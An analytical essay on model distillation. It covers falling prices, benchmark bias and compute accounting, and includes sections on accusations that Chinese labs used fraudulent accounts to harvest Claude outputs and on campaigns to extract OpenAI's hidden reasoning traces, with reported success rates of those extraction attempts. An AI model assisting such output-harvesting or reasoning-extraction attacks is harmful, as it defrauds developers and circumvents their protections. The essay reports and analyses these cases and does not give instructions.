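Comparing two models from the same developer removes some of the differences between companies. In October 2026, Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced its most capable models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full. A month later, Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) announced Muse Ember, intended for tasks that agents repeat all day, such as calling tools and reading long documents.

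The table compares Ember with Wonder and two other models, using figures from Meta and from Artificial Analysis' *Meta* (2026). All four ran at their highest reasoning setting. Artificial Analysis has changed its index since August, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

| Model | Score | Cost per task | Compared with Ember |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Ember | 36 | $0.14 | |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 36 | $0.41 | 3 times |
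| Muse Spark 1.3 | 37 | $2.39 | 17 times |
| Muse Wonder | 44 | $6.95 | 50 times |

Ember reached about four fifths of Wonder's score at a fiftieth of the cost. Wonder scored eight points higher, so the fiftyfold difference overstates the saving for equal ability. Muse Spark 1.3, Meta's previous flagship, is a better comparison because it scored only one point higher than Ember, and it cost 17 times as much. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, cost only three times as much as Ember.

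These are also prices, not Meta's costs. Meta hasn't disclosed Ember's size, so outsiders can't tell how much of the difference comes from a smaller model and how much from a lower profit margin. At their highest settings, models may reason much longer for a small gain. For example, when Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Muse Spark 1.3 on a set of office tasks, the model's highest setting used 62% more reasoning than the next one down.

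Ember may not be a distilled model. TrustList's *Muse Ember* (2026), an entry in a software directory, reports Meta as saying that Ember is the first model trained using Muse Wonder Full. That makes distillation likely, at least in the colloquial sense. But Wonder Full could instead have filtered training data or graded Ember's attempts during RL, and a directory entry is weak evidence for how a company trains its models. If Wonder Full was the teacher, the table compares Ember with the wrong model, because the score of 44 belongs to the ordinary Wonder.

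### How much of the fall comes from distillation

No study of these prices has isolated the effect of distillation, but one pattern in the data from Gundlach and colleagues suggests that distillation lowers prices. On GPQA Diamond, the price of reaching the highest range of scores fell by a factor of 31 a year, while the price of reaching the lowest range fell by a factor of only 1.7. Distillation could produce this pattern because a developer can copy an ability soon after the first teacher model has it, and the savings would slow as student models reach the limits of their size. Gundlach and colleagues suggest distillation and mixtures of experts as possible reasons. The same pattern could also appear if developers charge a premium for a new ability until competitors force the price down.

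Distillation can lower prices without making them fall faster. If developers had always sold students at a tenth of their teachers' price, prices would be lower in every year but would fall at the same rate. Distillation contributes to the yearly fall only if it becomes more common or if students get better relative to their teachers. Its spread since 2024 could therefore explain part of the recent fall, but this would not imply that prices will keep falling at the same rate.

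Several other causes could produce much of the same fall:

- **Training data and methods.** DeepSeek-V4-Flash beat an older model with almost three times as many active parameters before any post-training, which DeepSeek credited partly to better data.
- **Architecture.** Among open models, mixtures of experts offer the best value at moderate and high prices, while dense models do so only at the lowest scores. Gundlach and colleagues warn that the mixtures are often newer and may have other advantages.
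- **Shorter reasoning.** The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 outperforms GLM-5.2 in coding and costs slightly less* reports that Muse Spark 1.1 used 94 million output tokens on the Intelligence Index, compared with 141 million for GLM-5.2. It used a third fewer tokens and cost 30% less per task.
- **Chips and serving software.** Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power thus served almost 1.8 times as much of this work. An adjustment based on the raw performance of chips, like the factor of 1.4 above, would miss such gains and attribute them to algorithms.
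- **Margins and competition.** In July 2026, models near the frontier became two to three times cheaper to use in eight days, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, for instance, scored one point below Claude Fable 5 at $1.04 per task instead of $2.75.

The eight-day fall shows that these trends don't reflect technical progress alone. The technical work behind the new models must have taken much longer, so the drop partly reflects when companies launched them and what they chose to charge. Distillation can also increase competition, especially if a company trains on a rival's outputs, so some of its effect may be counted in the part of the fall that Gundlach and colleagues attribute to competition.

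These figures support an upper limit on distillation's effect better than an estimate of it. Distillation may well be one of the main reasons small models improve so quickly, but Gundlach and colleagues' threefold fall per year covers all the technical causes listed, including much of the improvement in serving software.

### How much benchmarks flatter cheap models

All these estimates assume that two models with the same score are equally useful. In its reply to Ord, Epoch AI doubted this for distilled models. It thinks heavily distilled models do disproportionately well on benchmarks and are more likely to fail on unfamiliar tasks. If so, the fast fall in costs might be partly an illusion. Epoch AI also expects that models below a certain size can't be capable general agents, however well they are distilled.

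Models with the same index score can differ widely on specific tasks. Ember and Haiku 5.5 both scored 36 on the index, but on AutomationBench, which tests business workflows, Ember scored 37.8 and Haiku 13.9. On FrontierCode, which tests whether code is good enough to add to a real project, Haiku scored 34.9 and Ember 27.2. A company that replaced either model with the other because their index scores matched could get much worse results on the tasks it cares about.

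One way to estimate the bias is to compare public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers are less likely to have trained on. *How far behind are open models?* does this with nine public and eight private benchmarks. For each benchmark, it sets score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and counts the months between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. For example, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 crossed some of the same thresholds 4.3 months later.

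Open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten months on private ones. Public tests therefore understated the gap by about four months, or almost half.

If the same bias applied to small distilled models, their real lag would be longer too. Adding four months to Epoch AI's estimate of 6 to 12 months for consumer cards would give 10 to 16 months. When a given score gets 5 to 10 times cheaper each year, its price falls by a factor of about 1.7 to 2.2 in four months, so a model that seems to offer a tenfold saving at equal ability might offer only a fivefold or sixfold one. A constant bias would not change the measured yearly rate of price decline, but the rate would look too fast if newer models were more closely tuned to the tests.

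This correction is rough because it compares open models with closed ones, not distilled models with others. Many open models are large, and Epoch AI warns that small ones are especially likely to be optimized for particular benchmarks, so their bias could be greater. Other problems make the gap on private tests look too big. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose versions may work less well than the originals, and OpenAI has access to most of the FrontierMath problems, which could inflate its scores. But developers also train on the kinds of task that private tests contain, so the gap in real work is probably even larger, according to the analysis.

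Harder tests can also widen the gap between small and large models. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Glimmer* gives the 30-billion-parameter model a score of 6 on the newer version of the Intelligence Index, down from 35 on the older one. The larger Muse Spark 1.3 fell from at least 59 to 37, so Glimmer went from at most three fifths of Spark's score to about a sixth. Weaker models naturally lose more when questions get harder, so the drop doesn't prove that Meta had tuned Glimmer to the old tests. But a claim such as "90% of the ability for a tenth of the price" depends heavily on which tests are in the index.

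Evidence from actual use is less systematic. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) asserts that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, whereas newer open models such as GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that bring Anthropic its revenue. The claim about R1 is surely too sweeping. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the benchmark gap was smallest when DeepSeek released R1 and has grown since. If Cloutier and colleagues are even roughly right, then open models became much more useful while falling further behind on benchmarks.

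## Case evidence: developers accused of training on rivals' models

Many of the leading open models come from Chinese developers that American competitors accuse of training on their models' outputs. If the accusations are true, these developers are a large test of the compression claim. A follower could overtake either the particular model it learned from or the frontier, which keeps moving while the follower learns.

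### Anthropic's accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI told American lawmakers that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on its models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). Eleven days later, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). It reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, though it does not sell access to them in China.

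| Company | Exchanges | Main abilities targeted | Relative to R1's 800,000 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers | 0.2 times |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | Agent tasks, coding, computer use, vision | 4 times |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | Agentic coding, tool use | 16 times |

The last column compares each total with the dataset DeepSeek used to train the six smaller models it distilled from R1. That dataset was enough to bring a 32B model to about 90% of R1's AIME score, so the two larger campaigns could have had a real effect. But an exchange may be only one step in a long agent task, and much less useful than a complete worked solution.

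Some of these uses go beyond copying answers. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers for reinforcement learning, and Anthropic reports that such campaigns can also produce tens of thousands of practice tasks. A student model trained by reinforcement learning on a rival's tasks and grades can find solutions that the rival's model would never have written, so such training is more likely than imitation to let a follower overtake the rival.

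Anthropic is highly confident about who was responsible. It describes the account data and other signs behind that judgment but does not publish the records. Its post includes no reply from any of the three accused companies. Just Security considers OpenAI's account to Congress corroboration, though OpenAI also competes with those companies. DeepSeek had answered a similar charge in 2025 by saying it had not deliberately trained R1's base model on OpenAI's outputs, although some web pages in its pretraining data contained them.

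### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July 2026, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build its flagship model, Kimi K3 (The News International, *US accuses China's Moonshot AI of distilling Anthropic Fable*, 2026). China rejected the claim and insisted that its AI sector had progressed independently (The News International, *Why China is rejecting US claims that Moonshot AI stole Anthropic technology*, 2026). Researchers interviewed for Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026) pointed to a lack of evidence, and some credited K3's own technical innovations.

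OpenAI made a separate accusation on September 30 in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an effort, first seen in early July, to obtain the reasoning its models hide from users. OpenAI attributed the core of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence for the link, according to Johnson (2026) in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*. Ruberry's (2026) short news report, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, includes no reply from Moonshot.

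The dates make this campaign weak evidence about K3. Activity peaked on July 24 and 25, when more than 4,000 users sent 16,000 requests, and K3 was due to become public by July 27. A developer can't do much with new training data in two days. The number of requests at the peak, including failed attempts, was also only 2% of the number of samples in R1's set. If OpenAI is right about who was responsible, the material was probably meant for a later model.

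### Exact traces compared with summaries

OpenAI shows users a summary of its models' reasoning and hides the full trace. On November 20 it published OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, which includes an experiment on how much the hidden part is worth to a student. The design and scores appear in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026):

1. A teacher of the same class as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra worked on programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks.
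2. Two copies of one student model trained on this work. One copy saw the exact traces, and the other saw only the summaries. The second copy also saw the final answers, according to 凤凰网's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).
3. Both students then had a light round of RL with rewards for correct answers.
4. Both took two security tests, ExploitBench and SEC-bench Pro. ExploitBench measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers.

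| Test | Stage | Reasoning allowed | Summaries | Exact traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before RL | Maximum | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before RL | Maximum | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | Maximum | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro | After RL | Maximum | 30.6 | 38.4 |
| ExploitBench | After RL | About 16,000 tokens | 18.0 | 13.6 |

With the maximum allowance of about 520,000 weighted tokens, the student trained on exact traces did better in every comparison. After RL, it did worse on ExploitBench when the allowance was small, probably because it had learned to reason at length, as R1's students did, and ran out of tokens.

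The light round of RL mattered more than the traces. The student trained on summaries scored 26.2 and 30.6 after RL, well above the 20.3 and 13.3 that the student trained on traces scored before RL. At least on these tests, a follower with only summaries could thus make up for the missing traces through its own training. The benefits of traces and RL also add up, since the student with both scored highest.

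OpenAI concludes that hiding traces limits how much capability a rival can take. It has an interest in that conclusion, and the experiment covers one student model and one training recipe, which OpenAI plans to vary. Full traces are also longer than summaries, so part of the benefit may come from training on more text. Without the teacher's scores, readers can't tell how close either version of the student came to matching the teacher.

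New protections for hidden reasoning traces may now be providing a better test of how much followers depend on them. In OpenAI's internal tests, attempts to obtain reasoning from earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time on average with GPT-6 Astra's original protections and 0.2% with those of GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. 日本時事新聞 reports that Anthropic announced in October that it had cut the amount of reasoning leaking from its own platform by a factor of 10 to 100 or more. If followers depend heavily on hidden traces, their progress should slow over the coming year. If they keep pace, they either need the traces less than their accusers think or have found another source.

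### The argument over dependence

Anthropic claims that the Chinese developers' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. In a joint advisory, three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accuse Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai as well as the three companies Anthropic named, and call distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement". The agencies say the companies have taken billions of tokens since late 2024 and now develop models faster and at lower cost as a result.

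MiniMax's behavior is some of the best evidence for this view. When Anthropic released a new model during the campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. It probably would not have switched so quickly unless it thought a stronger teacher was worth having.

The opposing view is that recent Chinese models owe little to American ones. In their last stage of training, DeepSeek's V4 and Moonshot's K3 both learned from specialist models that their own developers had trained. DeepSeek also pretrained V4-Flash on 32 trillion tokens, so even 10 billion tokens from rivals would be only 0.03% of the total.

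Neither fact is conclusive. The whole training set used to distill R1 into smaller models had 4.3 billion tokens, so a small amount of text can change a model a great deal after pretraining. An in-house specialist model may also have learned from another company's model, as happened at NVIDIA, an American developer, with the Chinese model DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

The two views are compatible if followers relied on stronger teachers at first and rely on them less now. The public evidence that these companies collected data from rivals' models on a large scale is stronger than the evidence that distillation is the core of their strategy. Showing that distillation is central would require knowing how good their models would have been without the collected data.

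A follower also faces limits besides its dependence on a teacher. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry group of frontier developers, explains that a student's abilities depend partly on how many outputs its developer can get and how much compute is available for training. CNAS (2026), a Washington research organization, lists three ways for China to catch up: distillation, getting more computing power, and industrial espionage. Anthropic argues that limits on chip exports would restrict distillation as well as ordinary training, since both need compute.

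### The gap between open and closed models

The accused developers have not caught up with the frontier, whatever they learned from rivals' models. In early 2026 the best open models were four months behind, which corresponds to an average of 8 points on Epoch AI's capabilities index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The same data allow a rough check on whether a follower can pass its teacher. These are the scores of Moonshot's open models and of the Claude models that it could have used:

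| Model | Released | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 149.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 155.3 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 151.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156.2 |

Kimi K2.6 scored slightly higher than Opus 4.5 but lower than Opus 4.6. It may therefore have surpassed the model it learned from if Moonshot relied mainly on Opus 4.5, but not if it used Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not report which models Moonshot used. K2.6's lead over Opus 4.5 is also smaller than the uncertainty in each score, which is about 3 points downward and 6 to 8 upward. Even if K2.6 did surpass Opus 4.5, Anthropic released two better models in the meantime.

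A steady four-month gap would arise if followers copied each new model as soon as it came out, but also if they worked independently with fewer chips or adopted ideas from published papers. The comparison also doesn't separate accused companies from others, because OpenAI and Google release some open models and Alibaba offers some of its stronger models only through a paid interface.

Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10²⁵ it estimates for GPT-5. K2.5 nevertheless scored only 1.8 points lower, less than six months later. If the speculative figure for GPT-5 is about right, something other than raw compute must have made up much of the difference. Distillation may have contributed, but so may better architecture and training methods, which also account for part of the falling prices discussed earlier.

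The gap also can't show how followers would fare if American developers slowed down, because a follower can stay four months behind while the leaders advance, whether or not it depends on distilling their models.

### Followers' research budgets

A developer at the frontier has to try many ideas that fail. A follower that learns from the leaders' models should be able to skip some of these attempts and spend a larger share of its research compute on the final training runs that produce released models. Denain and Wu (2026) checked this prediction in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, using the documents MiniMax and Z.ai published for their Hong Kong stock exchange listings.

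| Company | Period | Research compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax fits the prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to decide the question. They had to estimate the cost of the final runs from assumptions about chip prices and how efficiently the companies used their chips, so each share is uncertain.

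MiniMax's result is weaker than it looks. About 40% of its estimated training compute went into Hailuo 02, a video generator. Without the Hailuo models, its share drops to about 12%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because Denain and Wu could not remove the research on Hailuo from the total. Still, Claude does not generate video, and the campaign that Anthropic described targeted coding and tool use, so distillation from Claude can hardly explain why MiniMax needed fewer experiments for a video model.

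The periods may not match either, since MiniMax's figures stop in September 2025, five months before Anthropic reported the campaign. The comparison also lacks a control. American agencies accuse Z.ai of distillation too, so there are two alleged distillers with different shares, and OpenAI differs from both in size, products and date. Followers can also save on experiments by reading papers or knowing that something is possible. Fees for a rival's outputs may not be counted as compute.

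OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion on research compute outside final training runs, compared with about $190 million for Z.ai and $110 million for MiniMax. Z.ai and MiniMax still built competitive models. That would be expected if followers learn from leaders, by distillation or otherwise, but it doesn't show that either company could have led on its budget.

### Government responses

The American government has mainly issued accusations and advice. In a White House memo from April 2026, quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios alleged that coordinated campaigns "systematically extract capabilities from American AI models". In September, the agencies issued a joint advisory with recommendations for limiting the damage. OpenAI wants Congress to let the government identify and sanction foreign companies that extract capabilities. According to 凤凰网, it also supports three bills, including the Chip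 Security Act and the MATCH Act, as part of a push for tighter chip export controls.

China's government has denied the accusations. It has also warned of "countermeasures" if the United States tries to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale (2026) in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

The European Union regulates models partly by the compute used to train them, regardless of whose model was the teacher. Under its AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, which brings extra duties. The Act's recitals count generating synthetic data towards this total, along with pretraining and fine-tuning, and the European Commission's 2025 guidelines take the same approach.

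Counting a rival's compute in this way would rarely put a model over the threshold. If each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges contained 5,000 tokens and the teacher had 100 billion active parameters, generating them would have taken 1.3 × 10²² operations, at two operations per active parameter per token. That is about 0.1% of the threshold. Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, would stay below the threshold even with that amount added, although it scored nearly as high as GPT-5, which is well above the threshold.

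## Compute accounts: whether cheaper serving pays for more research

How much compute a cheaper student can free for research depends first on how much the developer now spends on serving.

### How developers divide their compute

Few developers publish this division, so several of the figures below are estimates. Research here includes training as well as experiments.

| Developer | Period | Research | Serving | Serving's share |
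|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about half | about half | 50% |
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| Anthropic | First half of 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | under 33% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | First half of 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

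Epoch AI based its 2024 figures for OpenAI on press reports of documents that the company had shown investors. The reported figures were $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for serving and $1 billion for research, with the research costs spread over several years. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies $2 billion of actual research spending. The serving figure probably leaves out what Microsoft spent on running OpenAI's models in its own products. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes a roughly even split.

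Epoch AI derived Anthropic's 2025 serving costs from reported revenue of $4.5 billion and a gross margin of 40%. It counts all of the remaining 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as serving compute. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai come from their stock exchange documents.

The newest evidence is Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing, made public in October 2026. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that research took most of the $8.9 billion spent on compute and that serving customers took an estimated share of less than a third. Erdil's observation that developers spend at least as much on serving as on training therefore fits OpenAI in 2025 better than Anthropic in 2026.

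### A model of freed compute

Count a developer's total compute as 1.

1. Serving takes a share s, which leaves 1 − s for research.
2. A fraction f of the serving compute goes to requests that the developer can move to a student.
3. The student handles those requests with 1/k as much compute, which saves 1 − 1/k of it.
4. Making the student takes a share d of the total.

The freed compute is then

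s × f × (1 − 1/k) − d,

and dividing it by 1 − s gives the growth in research compute.

Suppose serving takes 40% of the total, as at Anthropic in 2025, and the developer moves 70% of it to a student that costs a fifth as much. Leaving out d, this frees 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.224, or about 22% of the total. Research compute rises by 0.224/0.6, or about 37%.

The next table keeps serving at 40% and shows how much research compute grows with other values of f and k.

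| Share of serving moved | Student costs half as much | A fifth | A twentieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 16% | 19% |
| 50% | 17% | 27% | 32% |
| 70% | 23% | 37% | 44% |
| 100% | 33% | 53% | 63% |

A student model that costs a fifth as much to serve as its teacher saves 80% of what a free one would save on the same requests. Past that point, a developer gains more from a student that can take over more kinds of requests from the teacher than from an even cheaper one.

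The cost of distilling matters mainly to small companies. Suppose a teacher with 100 billion active parameters scores 10 trillion tokens to train a student with 20 billion. Scoring takes about 2 operations per parameter per token and training takes about 6, for a total of 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or about 2.2 million hours on an NVIDIA H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed. At $2 an hour, a typical rental price in Epoch AI's estimates, this costs about $4.4 million.

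If the student model cut the serving bill by 56% (0.7 × 0.8), Anthropic would have saved about $1.5 billion in 2025, MiniMax $21 million in nine months and Z.ai $5 million in half a year. Not counting failed attempts, the cost of distilling would be a negligible share of the saving for Anthropic, a fifth of it for MiniMax and nearly all of it for Z.ai.

### The ceiling

Even if serving needed no compute, research could use at most all of the developer's compute, which is 1/(1 − s) times what it had before, where s is the share that serving used.

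| Serving's share | Research gain in the example | Research gain if serving were free |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (Z.ai) | 3% | 5% |
| 21% (MiniMax) | 15% | 27% |
| 33% (upper limit for Anthropic in 2026) | 28% | 50% |
| 40% (Anthropic in 2025) | 37% | 67% |
| 50% (OpenAI in 2025) | 56% | 100% |

The gain also comes only once. After a developer moves its traffic to a student model, a better student next year can save only part of the compute that serving still uses. If serving's share of compute then stays constant, research compute grows at the same rate as total compute, however good the students are.

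Total compute has been growing much faster than these gains. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (November 2026). OpenAI's spending is growing about threefold a year. Worldwide computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, according to Jason Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. The table shows how long ordinary growth takes to match the gains from distillation when serving starts at 40%.

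| Yearly growth in compute | Time to match the example (37%) | Time to match free serving (67%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | 2.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 3-fold | 3.5 months | 5.6 months |
| 2.6-fold | 4.0 months | 6.4 months |
| None | Never | Never |

Spending is an imperfect measure of computing power because the price of compute changes. But at any of these rates, moving most traffic to a student model gives researchers about as much compute as they would otherwise have had three or four months later.

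Research compute can grow even when its share of the total falls, as OpenAI's recent history shows. Epoch AI estimates that the company's capacity rose from the equivalent of 386,000 H100 chips at the end of 2024 to 1.74 million a year later. If OpenAI divided its chips between research and other uses in the same proportions as its spending, its research compute tripled from the equivalent of about 284,000 H100s to 872,000, while research's share of the total fell from about three quarters to half.

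### If the supply of chips stopped growing

For a while, frontier developers can increase their compute faster than the world's supply of chips grows, because most AI compute probably goes to other uses, as Epoch AI points out. But investment in AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and Epoch AI thinks a sharp acceleration in chip production would require dramatic economic changes.

Signed contracts don't guarantee delivery either. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that about $214 billion of Anthropic's $895 billion in commitments depends on conditions, such as a supplier finding financing, or can end early. A war or a trade ban could stop deliveries altogether.

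With a frozen fleet, the 37% gain would no longer be a few months' head start. It would be the only growth in research compute available without cutting service, and it would still run out. Suppose the same requests need a third as much compute each year, which is about the technical share of the fall in prices described earlier and includes more than distillation. If demand stayed constant, the fleet would change as follows:

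| Year | Serving | Research | Growth in research compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 60% | |
| 1 | 13% | 87% | 44% |
| 2 | 4% | 96% | 10% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% | 3% |

About two thirds of the benefit comes in the first year and most of the rest in the second. After that, a developer facing a long shortage would have to find savings within its research.

Chinese developers are closest to this situation, since export controls restrict the chips they can buy. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Epoch AI expects those controls to keep the capability gap from narrowing much over the next two or three years. Yet Z.ai and MiniMax used so little of their compute for serving in 2025 that even if serving had required none, research compute would have risen by only 5% at Z.ai and 27% at MiniMax. Distillation can save them much more compute in training. Epoch AI estimates, with low confidence, that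 learning from rivals' models makes training compute several times as effective.

### Traffic that already runs on small models

The example assumes that a large model handles all the traffic at the start. But the leading developers already sell small models alongside large ones, so today's budgets include some of the savings.

Suppose a developer already sends 80% of its requests to a student that needs a fifth as much compute for each. If a request to the large model takes 1 unit, 100 requests take 20 × 1 + 80 × 0.2 = 36 units, and the large model uses 20 of them, or 56%. Moving half of its remaining requests to the student affects only 28% of serving compute. If serving uses 40% of total compute, research then gets 15% more compute instead of 37% more.

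In this example, past savings may be larger than those still to come. Without the student, the 100 requests would take 100 units instead of 36, and serving would need 111% of the developer's present compute. The developer could not have served that traffic and would have had to raise prices or turn users away. The ceiling therefore applies only to the compute that further distillation can free.

It is uncertain how many of the remaining requests could move to a smaller model. According to Epoch AI, people who compared answers from GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini preferred the larger model only about 56% of the time, so a small model would probably satisfy many ordinary users. But small models recall fewer facts, as o1-mini's scores showed, and preferences between single answers poorly predict how well a model will do on a long agent task.

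Customers can also move from a smaller model to a larger one. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment*, a summary of an interview with Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, reports that customers had been trying to use the smaller Sonnet for problems that needed the larger Opus, and that Anthropic cut the price of Opus when it launched version 4.5. If the summary is right, Anthropic had an incentive to move some traffic away from its cheaper model.

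### Rebound

Lower prices also increase use. If the developer passes its savings on and use of the moved requests grows by a factor u, those requests need u/k of their original compute. The freed compute becomes

s × f × (1 − u/k),

again leaving out the cost of distilling. With the values from the first example, this gives:

| Growth in use | Freed compute | Change in research compute |
|---|---|---|
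| None | 22% | +37% |
| 2-fold | 17% | +28% |
| 5-fold | 0% | 0% |
| 8-fold | −17% | −28% |

The last row is a case of the Jevons paradox, named after a 19th-century economist who argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) applies the term to AI as a whole, because compute is getting cheaper but use is growing so quickly that total spending keeps rising.

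Rough estimates of demand and supply also suggest a large rebound. Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand seems to be growing about tenfold. In the example, serving the same requests takes 44% as much compute as before (0.3 + 0.7/5), so the same chips could handle 2.3 times as many requests. If supply and demand kept growing at the estimated rates, demand would use up that extra capacity in 8 to 11 months.

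Not all of this demand is rebound in the strict sense, because better models and new users would increase it even at constant prices. Emberson and Sevilla also warn that the two growth rates are difficult to compare directly. When a developer decides how to use its freed chips, however, it matters more that customers are waiting than why demand grew.

The developers' accounts give mixed evidence on whether cheaper serving frees compute for research. The price of a given level of ability fell several-fold a year, yet serving's share of OpenAI's compute rose from about a quarter in 2024 to half in 2025. At Anthropic, that share seems to have dropped from 40% in 2025 to less than a third in early 2026. The estimates come from different sources and may not count the same costs, but they suggest that a developer can protect its research compute if it chooses to.

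Rao apparently described such a choice. According to Podcast Digest, Anthropic reserves a minimum amount of compute for developing models, however much customers want. This would prevent the losses in the last row of the table, but it would not ensure that freed compute goes to research, because a company already above its minimum could use it to serve waiting customers.

### Selling the freed compute

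A developer could also use the freed chips to sell more service and spend the income on research. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). If serving took less than $3 billion of compute, each dollar of serving compute brought in more than $5. Extra customers might bring in less than this average, and revenue also has to cover staff and other costs. Still, if a dollar of freed compute earned $2 after those costs, the developer could rent twice as much compute for research as it had used to serve the extra customers.

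Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, describe a compute feedback loop in which better AI brings more revenue, revenue buys more compute, and more compute produces better AI. The combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic rose from $30 billion to $105 billion in roughly the first eight months of 2026. A cheap student model can contribute to this loop even if it doesn't directly free any chips for research.

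Cheaper serving can pay for more research only while money can buy chips. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October 2026 and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?*, Hutcheson (2026) also concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more compute.

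*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists a failure to secure enough compute as a significant risk, partly because its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft also want chips for their own AI products. In the third quarter, Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of short-term compute, which it says costs significantly more than comparable compute under long contracts. Cape Fear Advisors calculates that Anthropic spent 58 cents on compute for each dollar of revenue that quarter, up from 48 cents in the previous one.

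A chip shortage makes the freed chips more valuable, but the developer can use them to replace expensive short-term compute instead of doing more research. If serving took a third of Anthropic's third-quarter bill of $9.9 billion, the student model in the example would save about $1.8 billion. Anthropic could then cancel more than a third of its short-term compute, leave research unchanged, and keep the whole saving as profit.

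OpenAI, by contrast, had reported revenue of $13 billion against costs of $34 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Investors were therefore paying for much of the research, and cheaper serving would first have reduced the loss.

If a developer always charges the same markup over its costs, it passes the whole saving on to customers, and its revenue from the moved requests changes in proportion to the compute they use, u/k. Revenue therefore rises only if use grows more than k-fold, which leaves no compute free for research. Smaller growth frees chips but lowers revenue. The developer can free chips and also raise profit only by keeping part of the saving instead of cutting prices in full. Competition limits how long it can do that, as the sudden price cuts of July 2026 showed.

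### Students as research tools

Research also involves running models, so a student model can save research compute even if developers move no chips from serving. Developers use models to write and filter training data, grade attempts in RL, and write and debug experiment code.

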